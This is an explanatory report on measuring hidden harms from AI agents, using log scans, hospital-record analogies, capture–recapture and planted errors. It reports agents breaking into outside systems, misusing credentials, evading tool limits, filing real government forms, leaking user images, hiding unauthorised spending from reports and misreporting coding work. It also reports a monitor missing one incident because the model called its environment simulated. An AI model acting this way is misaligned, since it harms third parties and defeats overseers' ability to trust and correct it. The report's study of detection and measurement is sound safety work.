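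Random samples usually miss rare harms. If agents broke into another company's systems in ten of a million runs, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one. A company looking for break-ins therefore has to scan every run, usually in two stages. A fast filter flags runs with a warning sign, such as a connection to an outside address, and then people or a language model judge the flagged runs.

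A scan gives a minimum count, because the filter can miss a harmful run and the judge can mark one as harmless. Reviewers can test the filter by reading some of the unflagged runs, but the test is weak when harms are rare. If they read 3,000 unflagged runs and found no harm, the rate among all unflagged runs could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

### What hospitals find in patients' records

Hospitals, like operators of AI agents, can wait for reports of harm or search their records for it. David Classen and colleagues (2011, Health Affairs) compared these approaches on 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Trained reviewers searched each record for "triggers", such as the use of an antidote or an order to stop a medicine abruptly, and read further where they found one. Physicians then confirmed whether care had harmed the patient. This review found 354 harmful events, compared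 with 35 found by an automated search of administrative codes and 4 recorded in the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services, examined why reports were missing. Physicians had already found harms in the records of Medicare patients, and the Inspector General asked the hospitals whether their staff had reported them. Staff had reported about 14%. Another 25% were kinds of events that staff commonly reported but had not reported in these cases. Staff had not thought the remaining 61% were reportable, for instance because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm looked like a known side effect.

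Fear of blame therefore cannot explain most of the gap. Staff left out harms that looked like the normal course of an illness, much as the clerk overlooked an error that looked like normal typing. The Inspector General's follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), found a smaller but still large gap.

The hospital figures can't be used to estimate total agent harm from the number of reported incidents. A patient's record usually includes what happened after treatment, but an agent's log often ends with the task, so log review may find a smaller share of the harm than a review of patient records does. Hospitals also have reporting systems and train their staff to use them. Most people who use agents have no such system or training, so incident reports about agents may be even less complete than those from hospitals.

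### The searches after the Hugging Face intrusion

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several AI companies searched their logs for similar cases. Anthropic started with about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents and announced them on 30 July. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three companies Claude had broken into had not noticed the break-ins.

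Anthropic later explained that an AI agent had done this first search and missed a set of transcripts of runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

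The filter suits the harm that Anthropic was looking for, since an agent cannot break into an outside company without contacting it. It would do little to find an agent that entered the wrong figure in its own user's files. A search for severe cases also leaves room for milder ones, and a month later Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of behaviour:

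- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal effect in the real world. In one group, Claude sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department's live website. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one was sent in May and 19 in August, and that officials had processed none of them when the problem was discovered. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents submitted the forms after their practice environments failed to load.

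OpenAI found more incidents as its staff read more agent logs. In late July it wrote that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed login details on other services. By mid-September it had found roughly two dozen incidents of undesirable behaviour, one person briefed on the matter told Reuters (published in The Jerusalem Post as *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*). The number was still rising, and OpenAI expected the review to take months.

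On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*), and the images came from users who had not opted out of having their data used for training. Those users would have had almost no way to notice. OpenAI removes names and contact details from such data before using it, which protects users but would also make it hard to identify and notify them.

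*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the other cases OpenAI described to affected organisations included bypassing access controls, using exposed credentials, injecting commands into a service and reaching the internal workings of running software. OpenAI also introduced the term "agent spam" for agents posting on other people's sites, which can alter information there. Some cases were much milder than the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents read Census data with public keys and reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

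Logs can also show what an agent leaves out of its own reports. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, describes an OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and did not mention the spending in its report.

Reuters reported that Google and Meta found similar behaviour after the intrusion prompted them to search. Google's best-known case is Gemini's break-in at three companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing before release. The number of cases a company discloses depends partly on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic would have announced three break-ins instead of four if it had stopped searching in July.

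### How long the harms went unreported

The table lists some of the cases that became public after the intrusion. The delay is the time between the event and the first public account of it.

| What the agents did | When | Who made it public | Public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January 2026 | Anthropic | 9 September | About 8 months |
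| OpenAI agents collected data from 55 websites | March to 20 September | Outside investigators | Late September | Up to about 6 months |
| Claude filed visa applications on a live site | May and August | Anthropic | October | About 5 months and 2 months |
| OpenAI agents made over 15,000 edits to a German wiki | From mid-May | Outside researchers | Early September | More than 3 months |
| OpenAI agents broke into an Australian health data portal | June | Australia's prime minister | 23 September | About 3 months |
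| OpenAI agents posted 53 user images | Not disclosed | OpenAI | 25 September | Unknown |

The delays had different causes. The Australian break-in went unnoticed for about two months until OpenAI uncovered it in August, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it at the United Nations about a month later. The wiki's moderators had noticed a problem by June, when they were already deleting the agents' pages. OpenAI also learned of it before the public did, but did not disclose it because the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Log review can help a company notice and trace a harm sooner, but the company still decides whether to publish.

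Outsiders found some of these cases without access to any developer's logs. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, describes how the digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security traced the activity on 55 sites, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, within days of starting. Most of the data was already public, so the number of sites shows how widely the agents operated but is a poor measure of harm.

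All of these cases come from training, testing or research, where the developer controls the agent and keeps the logs. They add to the public record two harms that ordinary incident reports tend to miss, privacy leaks and altered web pages. But the companies searched for agents that accessed things they should not have, and their categories do not cover agents that did permitted work badly, as in the payment terms example.

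### Which denominator

The incident rate calculated from Anthropic's figures depends on the denominator. The first three incidents involved six runs, because one of them happened in four separate runs of the same test. Six runs out of 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 23,500. The fourth incident brings the total to seven runs, and seven out of 481 million is about 1 in 69 million.

A third figure, 21%, is far higher. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately turned on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

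The highest and lowest of these rates differ by a factor of more than ten million, although each is calculated correctly. The institute's runs involved hacking tasks and internet access, while the wide scan included huge numbers of runs with no hacking task and perhaps no internet access. The counts also use different standards. Anthropic's scan looked for cases at least as severe as the known break-ins, whereas the institute's nine runs include any unsanctioned action with an outside effect.

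To learn how an agent behaves when it has the opportunity, an evaluator should calculate the rate using only the runs that offered one. Estimating the total harm to expect requires the rate across all runs and the number of runs. Neither rate applies to customers' agents, which are rarely instructed to attack anything. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

### The same log, two categories

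Even with the complete log, it can be unclear what kind of failure an incident was. In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet and Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. After weeks of further analysis, it described them as misalignment, meaning that the models themselves had behaved badly. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had recklessly pursued the task.

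The researchers reached this view partly by rerunning the Mythos 5 incident from chosen points with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. OpenAI revised its view similarly. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later as the work of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

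A researcher sorting the July announcements would have classified these events as misconfigurations and security breaches. Few logs will get weeks of expert attention, so most labels from large scans will resemble these first impressions.

Automated judges can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found they would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitors to classify the incident as having no real stakes.

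### 20,574 coding sessions

The company searches covered agents under test. The largest study of this kind on agents in real use is *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents in 1,639 software projects. Most of the logs were chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and saved in public projects. The rest came from SWE-chat, the collection that Yang and colleagues used to study agents' false reports.

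GPT-5.4 read each whole session and extracted episodes in which the agent and the developer were misaligned, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each claim and kept 16,118 of the 29,896 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. The researchers then developed a codebook over three rounds and had GPT-5.4 apply it to every episode. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the experts' agreed labels 81% of the time.

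| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the project's technical situation | 11.6% |
| It went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| It ran malformed commands or tool calls | 2.9% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels.)

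Most of these episodes would never reach an incident database. In 90.5% of them the developer lost only time and trust, for example because the agent kept asking for confirmation after being told to stop. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent that rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

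The public catalogues show a very different mix of harms from the logs. Data loss accounts for 44% of the ROGUE-AI incidents that caused harm in use, and destructive operations make up 24% of the safety failures that Al Hasan and Biswas collected from GitHub. Planted instructions are ROGUE-AI's largest category, while none of Tang and colleagues' seven categories involves an attacker.

Part of this difference arises because the catalogues include only harms or safety failures, whereas Tang and colleagues also count cases such as an agent ignoring a request about a to-do list. A fairer comparison uses only the 1,372 episodes that damaged a system, but just 0.8% of those were hard to reverse. The two measures still do not match, because Al Hasan and Biswas would also count a deletion that the developer could undo. Even so, lasting destruction clearly dominates published accounts of agents,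 although it is a tiny part of what developers complain about while they work.

The largest group in the Carnegie Mellon taxonomy is agents that overstep what their users asked for (38% of incidents), and the largest group in the coding sessions is broken instructions. The percentages are nearly identical only by coincidence, since the definitions differ, but a developer could reasonably conclude from both sources that agents often fail to respect limits.

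### Objections as a filter

Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back in the conversation. The total number of sessions in their logs is known, but problems that developers missed or quietly fixed by hand were not counted. The researchers point out that this affects some categories more than others. People usually object when an agent ignores an instruction, but may repair a small coding error themselves.

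The second pass made this dependence stricter. When the researchers inspected 100 first-pass episodes, they found that GPT-5.4 sometimes criticised an agent although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. They treated these cases as errors, which is right for a study of how developers experience failure. But a developer who missed a harm would also express no dissatisfaction, so the rule would remove that harm too.

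Yang and colleagues found a false claim in 37% of a random sample of agents' reports. Tang and colleagues, whose search relied on developers' objections, found about 3,640 episodes of misreporting, which would cover only 18% of their sessions even if each came from a different one. The comparison is loose, since Yang and colleagues used only SWE-chat and also counted smaller errors, but it suggests that developers let at least half of such claims pass without comment.

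Developers who supervise agents less closely will probably object to fewer of their mistakes. Tang and colleagues compared agents inside a code editor, where the developer watches each change, with agents run from the command line, which developers watch less closely and tend to give larger tasks. Of the episodes that damaged a system, 7.8% affected something outside the project in the command-line sessions, compared with 1.6% in the editor sessions.

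### From more than 100 cases to 18

Reviewers who find problems in agent logs may publish only some of them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests of various models. METR judged more than 100 solutions in those tests to be cheating, and it chose the 18 that seemed most interesting in a quick, informal review.

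This is a sensible way to assemble examples, but it affects any percentage calculated from the list. METR's tests supply 18 of the 44 incidents, or 41%. If the list had included 100 cheating solutions in place of those 18 incidents, they would have made up 100 of 126, or 79%, even though the agents' behaviour would have been the same.

The other 26 incidents depend on what companies chose to share. An AI agent that METR used to search public documents found 21 incidents in Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and three in an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more anonymously. Nearly half of the catalogue therefore comes from one company's documents, and 13 of those 21 incidents concern a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that published less would appear less often, even if its models behaved the same way.

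METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and for deception. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is true of the listed cases, but an agent that had erased its traces would have been much less likely to be listed.

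METR warns that it "cannot rule out the existence of much more severe incidents" that companies did not report or did not catch. Better disclosure would address the first problem and better monitoring the second, but outsiders cannot tell from the catalogue which problem matters more.

### Where logs fall short

Anthropic could scan 481 million transcripts because they came from its own testing and training. Customers' logs contain emails, contracts and medical details, and many customers would object to a developer or researcher reading them. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by using logs that developers had published or agreed to share, but their sample under-represents private projects and work inside companies. A company can review its own agents' logs without sending them anywhere, and it has the background knowledge to recognise a wrong payment term, but its findings stay inside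 the company unless it publishes them.

What outside reviewers can find also depends on the terms of their access. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood Research researchers who examined the Hugging Face intrusion to roughly the week of the breach. Two people familiar with OpenAI's own investigation told Reuters that it was tightly restricted and shaped by company lawyers. Anthropic's broader agreement with METR runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

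Some harms cannot be recognised from the log alone. A log can contain the figure an agent wrote into a price list, but a reviewer needs the original list to know the figure is wrong. Tang and colleagues could not tell how 90.7% of their episodes ended, because the conversation stopped or moved on. In 27% they could see that something had failed but not why, and for misreported work this rose to 48%.

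The consequences of an agent's actions usually happen outside its logs. If an agent sends a client's details to the wrong person, its log ends with a successful delivery, and no log records the trouble this later causes the client. Similarly, bad advice that an employee acts on, or dependence on a chatbot that builds up over months, may leave no single session that looks harmful.

Reviewers of hospital records run into the same limit, though less often. Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues (2007) compared record review with the incident reporting system at a large English hospital and found 324 incidents in about 1,000 admissions. Only record review found 270 of them, both methods found 33, and only staff reports found the other 21, so a review of the patients' notes alone would have missed those 21.

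## Estimating what is missing and correcting for it

Staff at that English hospital reported 54 incidents, and the record review also found 33 of them, or 61%. The review found 303 incidents in all. If it also found 61% of the incidents that staff did not report, the true total would be about 496. The two methods together found 324, so both would have missed about 172.

Statisticians call this technique capture–recapture because ecologists first used it to count animals, marking the ones they caught and checking how many marked ones turned up in a second catch. Analysts of agent incidents can use it too. They can also compare odds, divide counts by estimated visibility, or plant known errors and count how many of them people notice.

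### Overlap between sources

Suppose one list contains n₁ events, another contains n₂, and m events are on both. If the lists are independent, the second list catches the same share of the first list's events (m / n₁) as of all events (n₂ / N). The total is therefore

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Among incidents with "agent" in the title, Wang and colleagues found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with six in both. They used these figures to show that neither repository was enough on its own. Applying this calculation to the same figures gives an estimated total of 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53, compared with the 30 different incidents found. Chapman's correction, which reduces the formula's bias in small samples, gives (21 × 17 / 7) − 1 = 50. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* used this correction to estimate how many patients at a French hospital had kidney damage caused by medicines.

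An estimate based on six shared incidents is fragile. If the repositories had shared four, the simple formula would have given an estimated total of 80, and if they had shared eight, 40. An approximate 95% interval around Chapman's figure runs from the 30 incidents already seen to about 72. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* suggests that low overlap between its three data sources may explain its wide intervals.

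The method also requires both lists to use the same definition of a case, and the analyst to recognise every match. AIAAIC accepts controversies that the AI Incident Database would reject, so some of its 20 incidents may have had no chance of appearing in both. The analyst might also miss a match if only one of an incident's two titles contains "agent". Both problems make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. Matching would be even harder with the OECD monitor, since Mengesha and colleagues found that some of its entries are composite stories, not single events.

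Shared reliance on news instead makes the estimate too low, because a widely covered incident will probably be in both repositories and an uncovered one in neither. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) notes the same problem in public health, where lists often depend on each other in this way.

Suppose agents cause 200 incidents in a year and newspapers cover 40 of them. If two repositories each independently pick up half of the 40, each holds about 20 and they share about 10. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, which is the number of covered incidents and omits the other 160. Now suppose 20 of the 40 make headlines, and each repository has a 90% chance of including any one of them. The other 20 appear only in small outlets and each have a 10% chance. Each repository still holds about 20 incidents, but they share about 16, so the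 estimate falls to about 24.

The estimate of 53 therefore does not account for harms that neither repository could have recorded. Kumar and colleagues likewise note that the 115 duplicates they merged cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found. If neither list has any reports in a category, Chapman's formula gives (1 × 1 / 1) − 1 = 0, however many harms there were.

### A range instead of a single estimate

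An analyst who knows that two lists depend on each other can allow for it. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, estimated the number of people who inject drugs in Brussels from three samples that might not have been independent. They set limits on the strength of the dependence and reported the range of totals that those limits allow. With two lists, the number of missing events is

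missing = odds ratio × (only on list 1 × only on list 2) / on both

The odds ratio compares the odds that an event is on one list if it is on the other with the odds if it is not. It equals 1 when the lists are independent. For the agent incidents, the estimated number missing from both lists is the odds ratio times 14 × 10 / 6.

| Odds ratio between the repositories | Missing incidents | Total |
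|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 42 |
| 1 | 23 | 53 |
| 3 | 70 | 100 |
| 10 | 233 | 263 |

The repositories' data cannot show which row is right. The repositories rely on the same newspapers, which makes the lower rows more plausible, but an analyst would have to argue for a limit based on how the editors work.

Overlap is also misleading when one list copies from another. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, compare this to catching fish and setting some aside to count in the second catch. If AIAAIC's editors had copied three of the six shared incidents from the AI Incident Database, those three would give no information about the total. AIAAIC would have found 17 incidents by itself, three of them shared, and the estimate would rise to 17 × 16 / 3, or about 91.

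Adding more lists does not solve this. Jones and colleagues used three lists of people in England with drug problems, taken from treatment services, arrests and probation, which together contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models fit the lists perfectly but estimated totals from 288,000 to 927,000. Experts considered the highest figure infeasible because of surveys and death records, but the models' fit gave no reason to reject it. Researchers studying AI agents have no comparable outside figures.

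The method works better when the sources differ in kind. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, grouped the sources for 1,562 recorded incidents into international bodies, governments, charities and the media. Their model allows for dependence between the groups and for deadlier incidents being easier to record. It estimates that there were between 2,170 and 2,952 deadly incidents from 2014 to 2025, so the records contain 53% to 72% of them. Smaller incidents were the most likely to be missing.

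A catalogue of agent incidents that recorded every source for each event could support a similar model. But each group of sources has some chance of learning about a death at sea, because there may be survivors, relatives or wreckage, while an altered price list may leave no witness.

### Comparing odds, as in drug safety

Drug regulators collect voluntary reports of suspected side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Analysts can still learn something by comparing the mix of reports for one drug with the mix for others. They can compare agents in the same way. The numbers below are invented.

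| | Deletions | Leaks | Deletions per leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, true number | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.25 |
| Browser agents, true number | 2,000 | 40,000 | 0.05 |
| Coding agents, reported | 500 | 40 | 12.5 |
| Browser agents, reported | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |

For both kinds of agent, deletions outnumber leaks in the reports, although leaks are actually more common. The odds ratio is still correct. It is the coding agents' deletions per leak divided by the browser agents', which is 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 for the true numbers and 12.5 / 2.5 = 5 for the reports.

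The ratio is right because visibility in this example is the product of an agent effect and a category effect. People are five times as likely to report a harm by a coding agent as the same harm by a browser agent, and 50 times as likely to report a deletion as a leak by the same agent. The agent effect applies equally to an agent's deletions and leaks, so it cancels when the analyst divides deletions by leaks. The category effect multiplies both agents' deletions per leak by 50, so it cancels when the analyst divides one agent's figure by the other's.

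Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002) proved in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* that general under-reporting of a drug or a reaction does not bias the odds ratio, but reporting differences specific to a drug-reaction pair do. In their example, doctors and patients rarely report hair loss from chemotherapy because they accept it as a side effect, but they report it fairly often when an antifungal drug for nails causes it. The same bias could arise for AI agents if developers rarely reported a coding agent that overwrote a file because they considered it routine, while office workers often reported an email assistant that did so.

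Publicity about one product can inflate the odds ratio. Suppose a deletion by a coding agent makes the news, and reports of deletions by coding agents then triple from 500 to 1,500. The odds ratio rises from 5 to 15, although the agents behave as before. If reports of leaks by coding agents had also tripled, the ratio would have stayed at 5.

*Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* (Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably a real case of publicity increasing reports. Among US reports from 2018 to 2024, 87 of 33,267 about the weight-loss and diabetes drug semaglutide mentioned panic attacks, compared with 28 of 54,282 about a related drug, dulaglutide. The odds ratio was 5.08, but it was 2.24 in reports received before July 2023, when European regulators began a review of semaglutide's safety. After adjustment for age, sex and the reason for treatment, it was 1.38, with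 a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.75, so there may have been no difference. Reports of panic attacks rose from 6.7 per 10,000 semaglutide reports in 2018–2022 to 42.0 in 2023–2024, while clinical trials and studies of patients found no consistent increase. An analyst of agent incidents could similarly calculate separate ratios for reports made before and after the Replit deletion.

A combination effect can also hide a real difference. Security researchers can scan the public apps that coding agents build for exposed data, as Palmer did, but they cannot scan the forms that a browser agent fills in. If such scans raised reported leaks by coding agents from 40 to 200, the odds ratio would fall from 5 to 1.

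Small counts add uncertainty. The reported ratio of 5 has a wide 95% interval, about 2 to 12, mainly because it depends on only eight leaks by browser agents. For a harm with no reports, the ratio is zero or undefined.

Even a sound ratio is only a comparison, and Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, warn against using it to estimate how often a reaction occurs or to rank drugs by safety. They also describe "masking", in which many reports of a well-known reaction make a rarer one harder to detect. Similarly, a large number of deletion reports in an agent catalogue could make other harms harder to detect.

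### Dividing counts by visibility

If the visibility of a category were known, the number of harms would follow from a division:

harms = reports / visibility

*drpop* (2021), a paper on capture–recapture software, also estimates totals by dividing the number of cases seen by the estimated probability of seeing one. The table uses the four visibilities from the earlier invented example, but with 100,000 harms instead of 1,000.

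| Category | Reports | Visibility | Estimated harms | Harms added by one more report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 428 | 0.0855 | about 5,000 | 12 |
| Wrong purchases | 243 | 0.0243 | 10,000 | 41 |
| Privacy leaks | 63 | 0.0025 | about 25,000 | 400 |
| Silent corruption | 18 | 0.0003 | 60,000 | 3,333 |

The division recovers the true order of the categories. But a single report of corruption that is mistaken, or that an editor overlooks, changes the estimate by 3,333 harms. In the original example of 1,000 harms, the most likely estimate of corruption was zero and a single report would have given 3,333, so no possible estimate was close to the true 600.

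The estimate is just as sensitive to the visibility figure, which would be little better than a guess. The table assumes that people notice 10% of corrupted files. The 18 reports imply 300,000 cases if people notice 2%, and 12,000 if they notice 50%. Even after decades of research, estimates of the share of drug reactions that get reported vary widely. In the middle half of the studies that *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* reviewed, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported. A hundred reports could therefore stand for between about 560 and 5,000 reactions.

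Visibility can also change after the harm has happened. The painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks, and its manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, studied 2,422 heart attacks linked to the drug in the World Health Organization's database of reports. About 93% had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the risk became public. Dividing the early reports by the later visibility would have made the drug look nearly harmless. In European health records, which don't depend on anyone suspecting the drug, a warning sign appeared in 2000, four years earlier than in the reports. The analysis of those records did not correct for other differences between patients, so part of that early sign may have been bias.

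An analyst should therefore publish a range. In the example, corruption could account for anywhere from 12,000 to 300,000 harms, which is too wide a range to give a useful percentage. Corruption is still more common than deletion if the estimate of 5,000 deletions is roughly right. But the range includes the estimate for privacy leaks, about 25,000, so the analyst can't tell whether corruption is more common than privacy leaks.

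A range also works for a category with no reports. If the visibility is 0.0003, 10,000 cases would still have a 5% chance of producing no reports (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05). A table entry of "0 reports, up to about 10,000 harms" is clumsy but more accurate than leaving the category out.

### Planting known errors

A better figure for visibility can come from errors that somebody makes on purpose. Software testers call this error seeding. The calculation has two steps:

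detection rate = planted errors found / errors planted

real errors = real errors found / detection rate

Suppose the company whose clerk found the wrong payment terms plants 50 wrong terms in its supplier records, keeps a private list of them, and corrects them after three months. Staff notice five, a detection rate of 10%. Over the same period they notice 12 errors that the company's agent made, so the agent probably made about 120. With only 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%, so the agent may have made between roughly 56 and 280 errors.

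The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as the real ones. To avoid paying anyone late, the company might change only the records of suppliers it no longer uses. Staff seldom open those records, so they would miss a larger share of the planted errors than of the real ones, and the estimate of 120 would be too high. If the company planted absurd terms, such as payment after 900 days, staff would notice nearly all of them, and the estimate would be too low. Staff who know about the exercise will also look harder than usual.

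Planted errors can show how often people trace an error to the agent, as well as how often they notice it. For this, the agent can make the planted changes through its usual account, and the company can ask the staff who spot them what they think went wrong. Researchers can check the last step, entry into a database, by taking a list of published failures and counting how many the database holds. Disclosure is the hardest step to test, because a company that plants an error knows it was not a real failure.

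Several agent studies have tested reviewers on errors that people had already identified, which allows a similar correction. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra found 87% of the false claims, and 91% of its flags were right. If it performed as well on a company's logs and flagged 1,000 claims, about 910 of those would be false, and the logs would contain about 1,050 false claims in total (910 / 0.87). A weaker method can need a much larger correction. The search for suspicious text patterns in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so its count would need to be multiplied by about 4.3.

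These rates cover only errors that human labellers or a careful reading of the records had found. Planting errors is a better test for silent harms because a planted error counts even if nobody could have found it. However, the test's designers still have to think of the right kind of error. For example, a test of Anthropic's new monitors could have overstated their performance if the planted actions had lacked the kind of misleading explanation that hid the Mythos 5 incident.

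### Rules for building categories

None of these techniques can produce reliable percentages from a set of incident reports, but researchers can still build categories that show the gaps. Suppose a researcher sorts 60 invented reports into the following list.

| Category | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | 31 | 52% |
| Leaked data | 18 | 30% |
| Wrong purchases | 9 | 15% |
| Other | 2 | 3% |

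The researcher should start by recording how each event became known. Users or journalists made 27 of the deletions public, vendors found three in their own reviews, and a security researcher demonstrated one. Researchers demonstrated 16 of the 18 leaks, a vendor found one, and a user reported the other. Users reported all nine purchases. The two reports under "Other" came from one company's audit of its logs, and both involved an agent skipping an identity check, so they should have their own category for broken rules.

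Realised harm needs a separate field, because the way an incident was discovered does not establish whether it caused harm. In the Agent Incident Registry, attacks and accidents usually cause harm and researchers' findings usually do not, but 28 of the 487 records are exceptions. One began as a researcher's private report to a vendor, but Microsoft's Copilot had already returned private code and working passwords from its cache. In the invented list, 30 deletions, nine purchases and only two leaks harmed somebody, while the skipped checks were near misses.

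The categories should not be ranked by their raw counts. *Big Data, Selection Bias, and Mortality in Conflict* (Price and Ball, 2014) gives the example of a war in which nearly all killings in cities are recorded but few in the countryside are. An analyst who trusted the counts would conclude that most of the violence was in the cities. With the invented visibilities above, the 30 reported harmful deletions imply a total of about 350, and the two reported harmful leaks imply 800. If each visibility could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the ranges are 117 to 1,053 deletions and 267 to 2,400 leaks, which overlap too much to show which category is larger.

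A category with no reports should stay on the list if experiments or logs support it. Altered records qualify because of the document-editing experiment. The evidence should come from agents doing realistic tasks, and the list should cite it. A threat that somebody has only described would not qualify. Without these limits, researchers could add any harm they could imagine, until the list was too long to use.

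Finally, the list should include what the reports could not have shown. Kumar and colleagues mark a field as unknown when the source lacks the information. In 390 of their 487 records, information about whether safeguards worked is missing from the sources, and they do not take this as evidence that there were no safeguards. Wang and colleagues recorded only two levels of autonomy because incident reports seldom include whether the user had to approve actions or whether the agent ran in the background.

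After these changes, the list looks like this, in alphabetical order:

| Category | Realised harm | Demonstrations and near misses | How the events became known | What the reports could not have shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered records | 0 | 0 | No reports; included because of experiments on simulated jobs | Errors that nobody compared with the original |
| Broken rules | 0 | 2 | One company's audit | Breaches at companies that don't audit their logs |
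| Deleted data | 30 | 1 | Users and press 27, vendors 3, researcher 1 | Deletions of data that nobody has needed since |
| Leaked data | 2 | 16 | Researchers 16, vendor 1, user 1 | Leaks whose recipients kept quiet |
| Wrong purchases | 9 | 0 | Users 9 | Overpayments that looked like normal prices |

A developer who divided 60 tests according to the original counts would have written 31 for deletions, 18 for leaks and none for altered records. The revised list includes altered records without setting the number of tests for each category. The developer would have to decide that based on how much damage each harm could do and how hard it would be to reverse.
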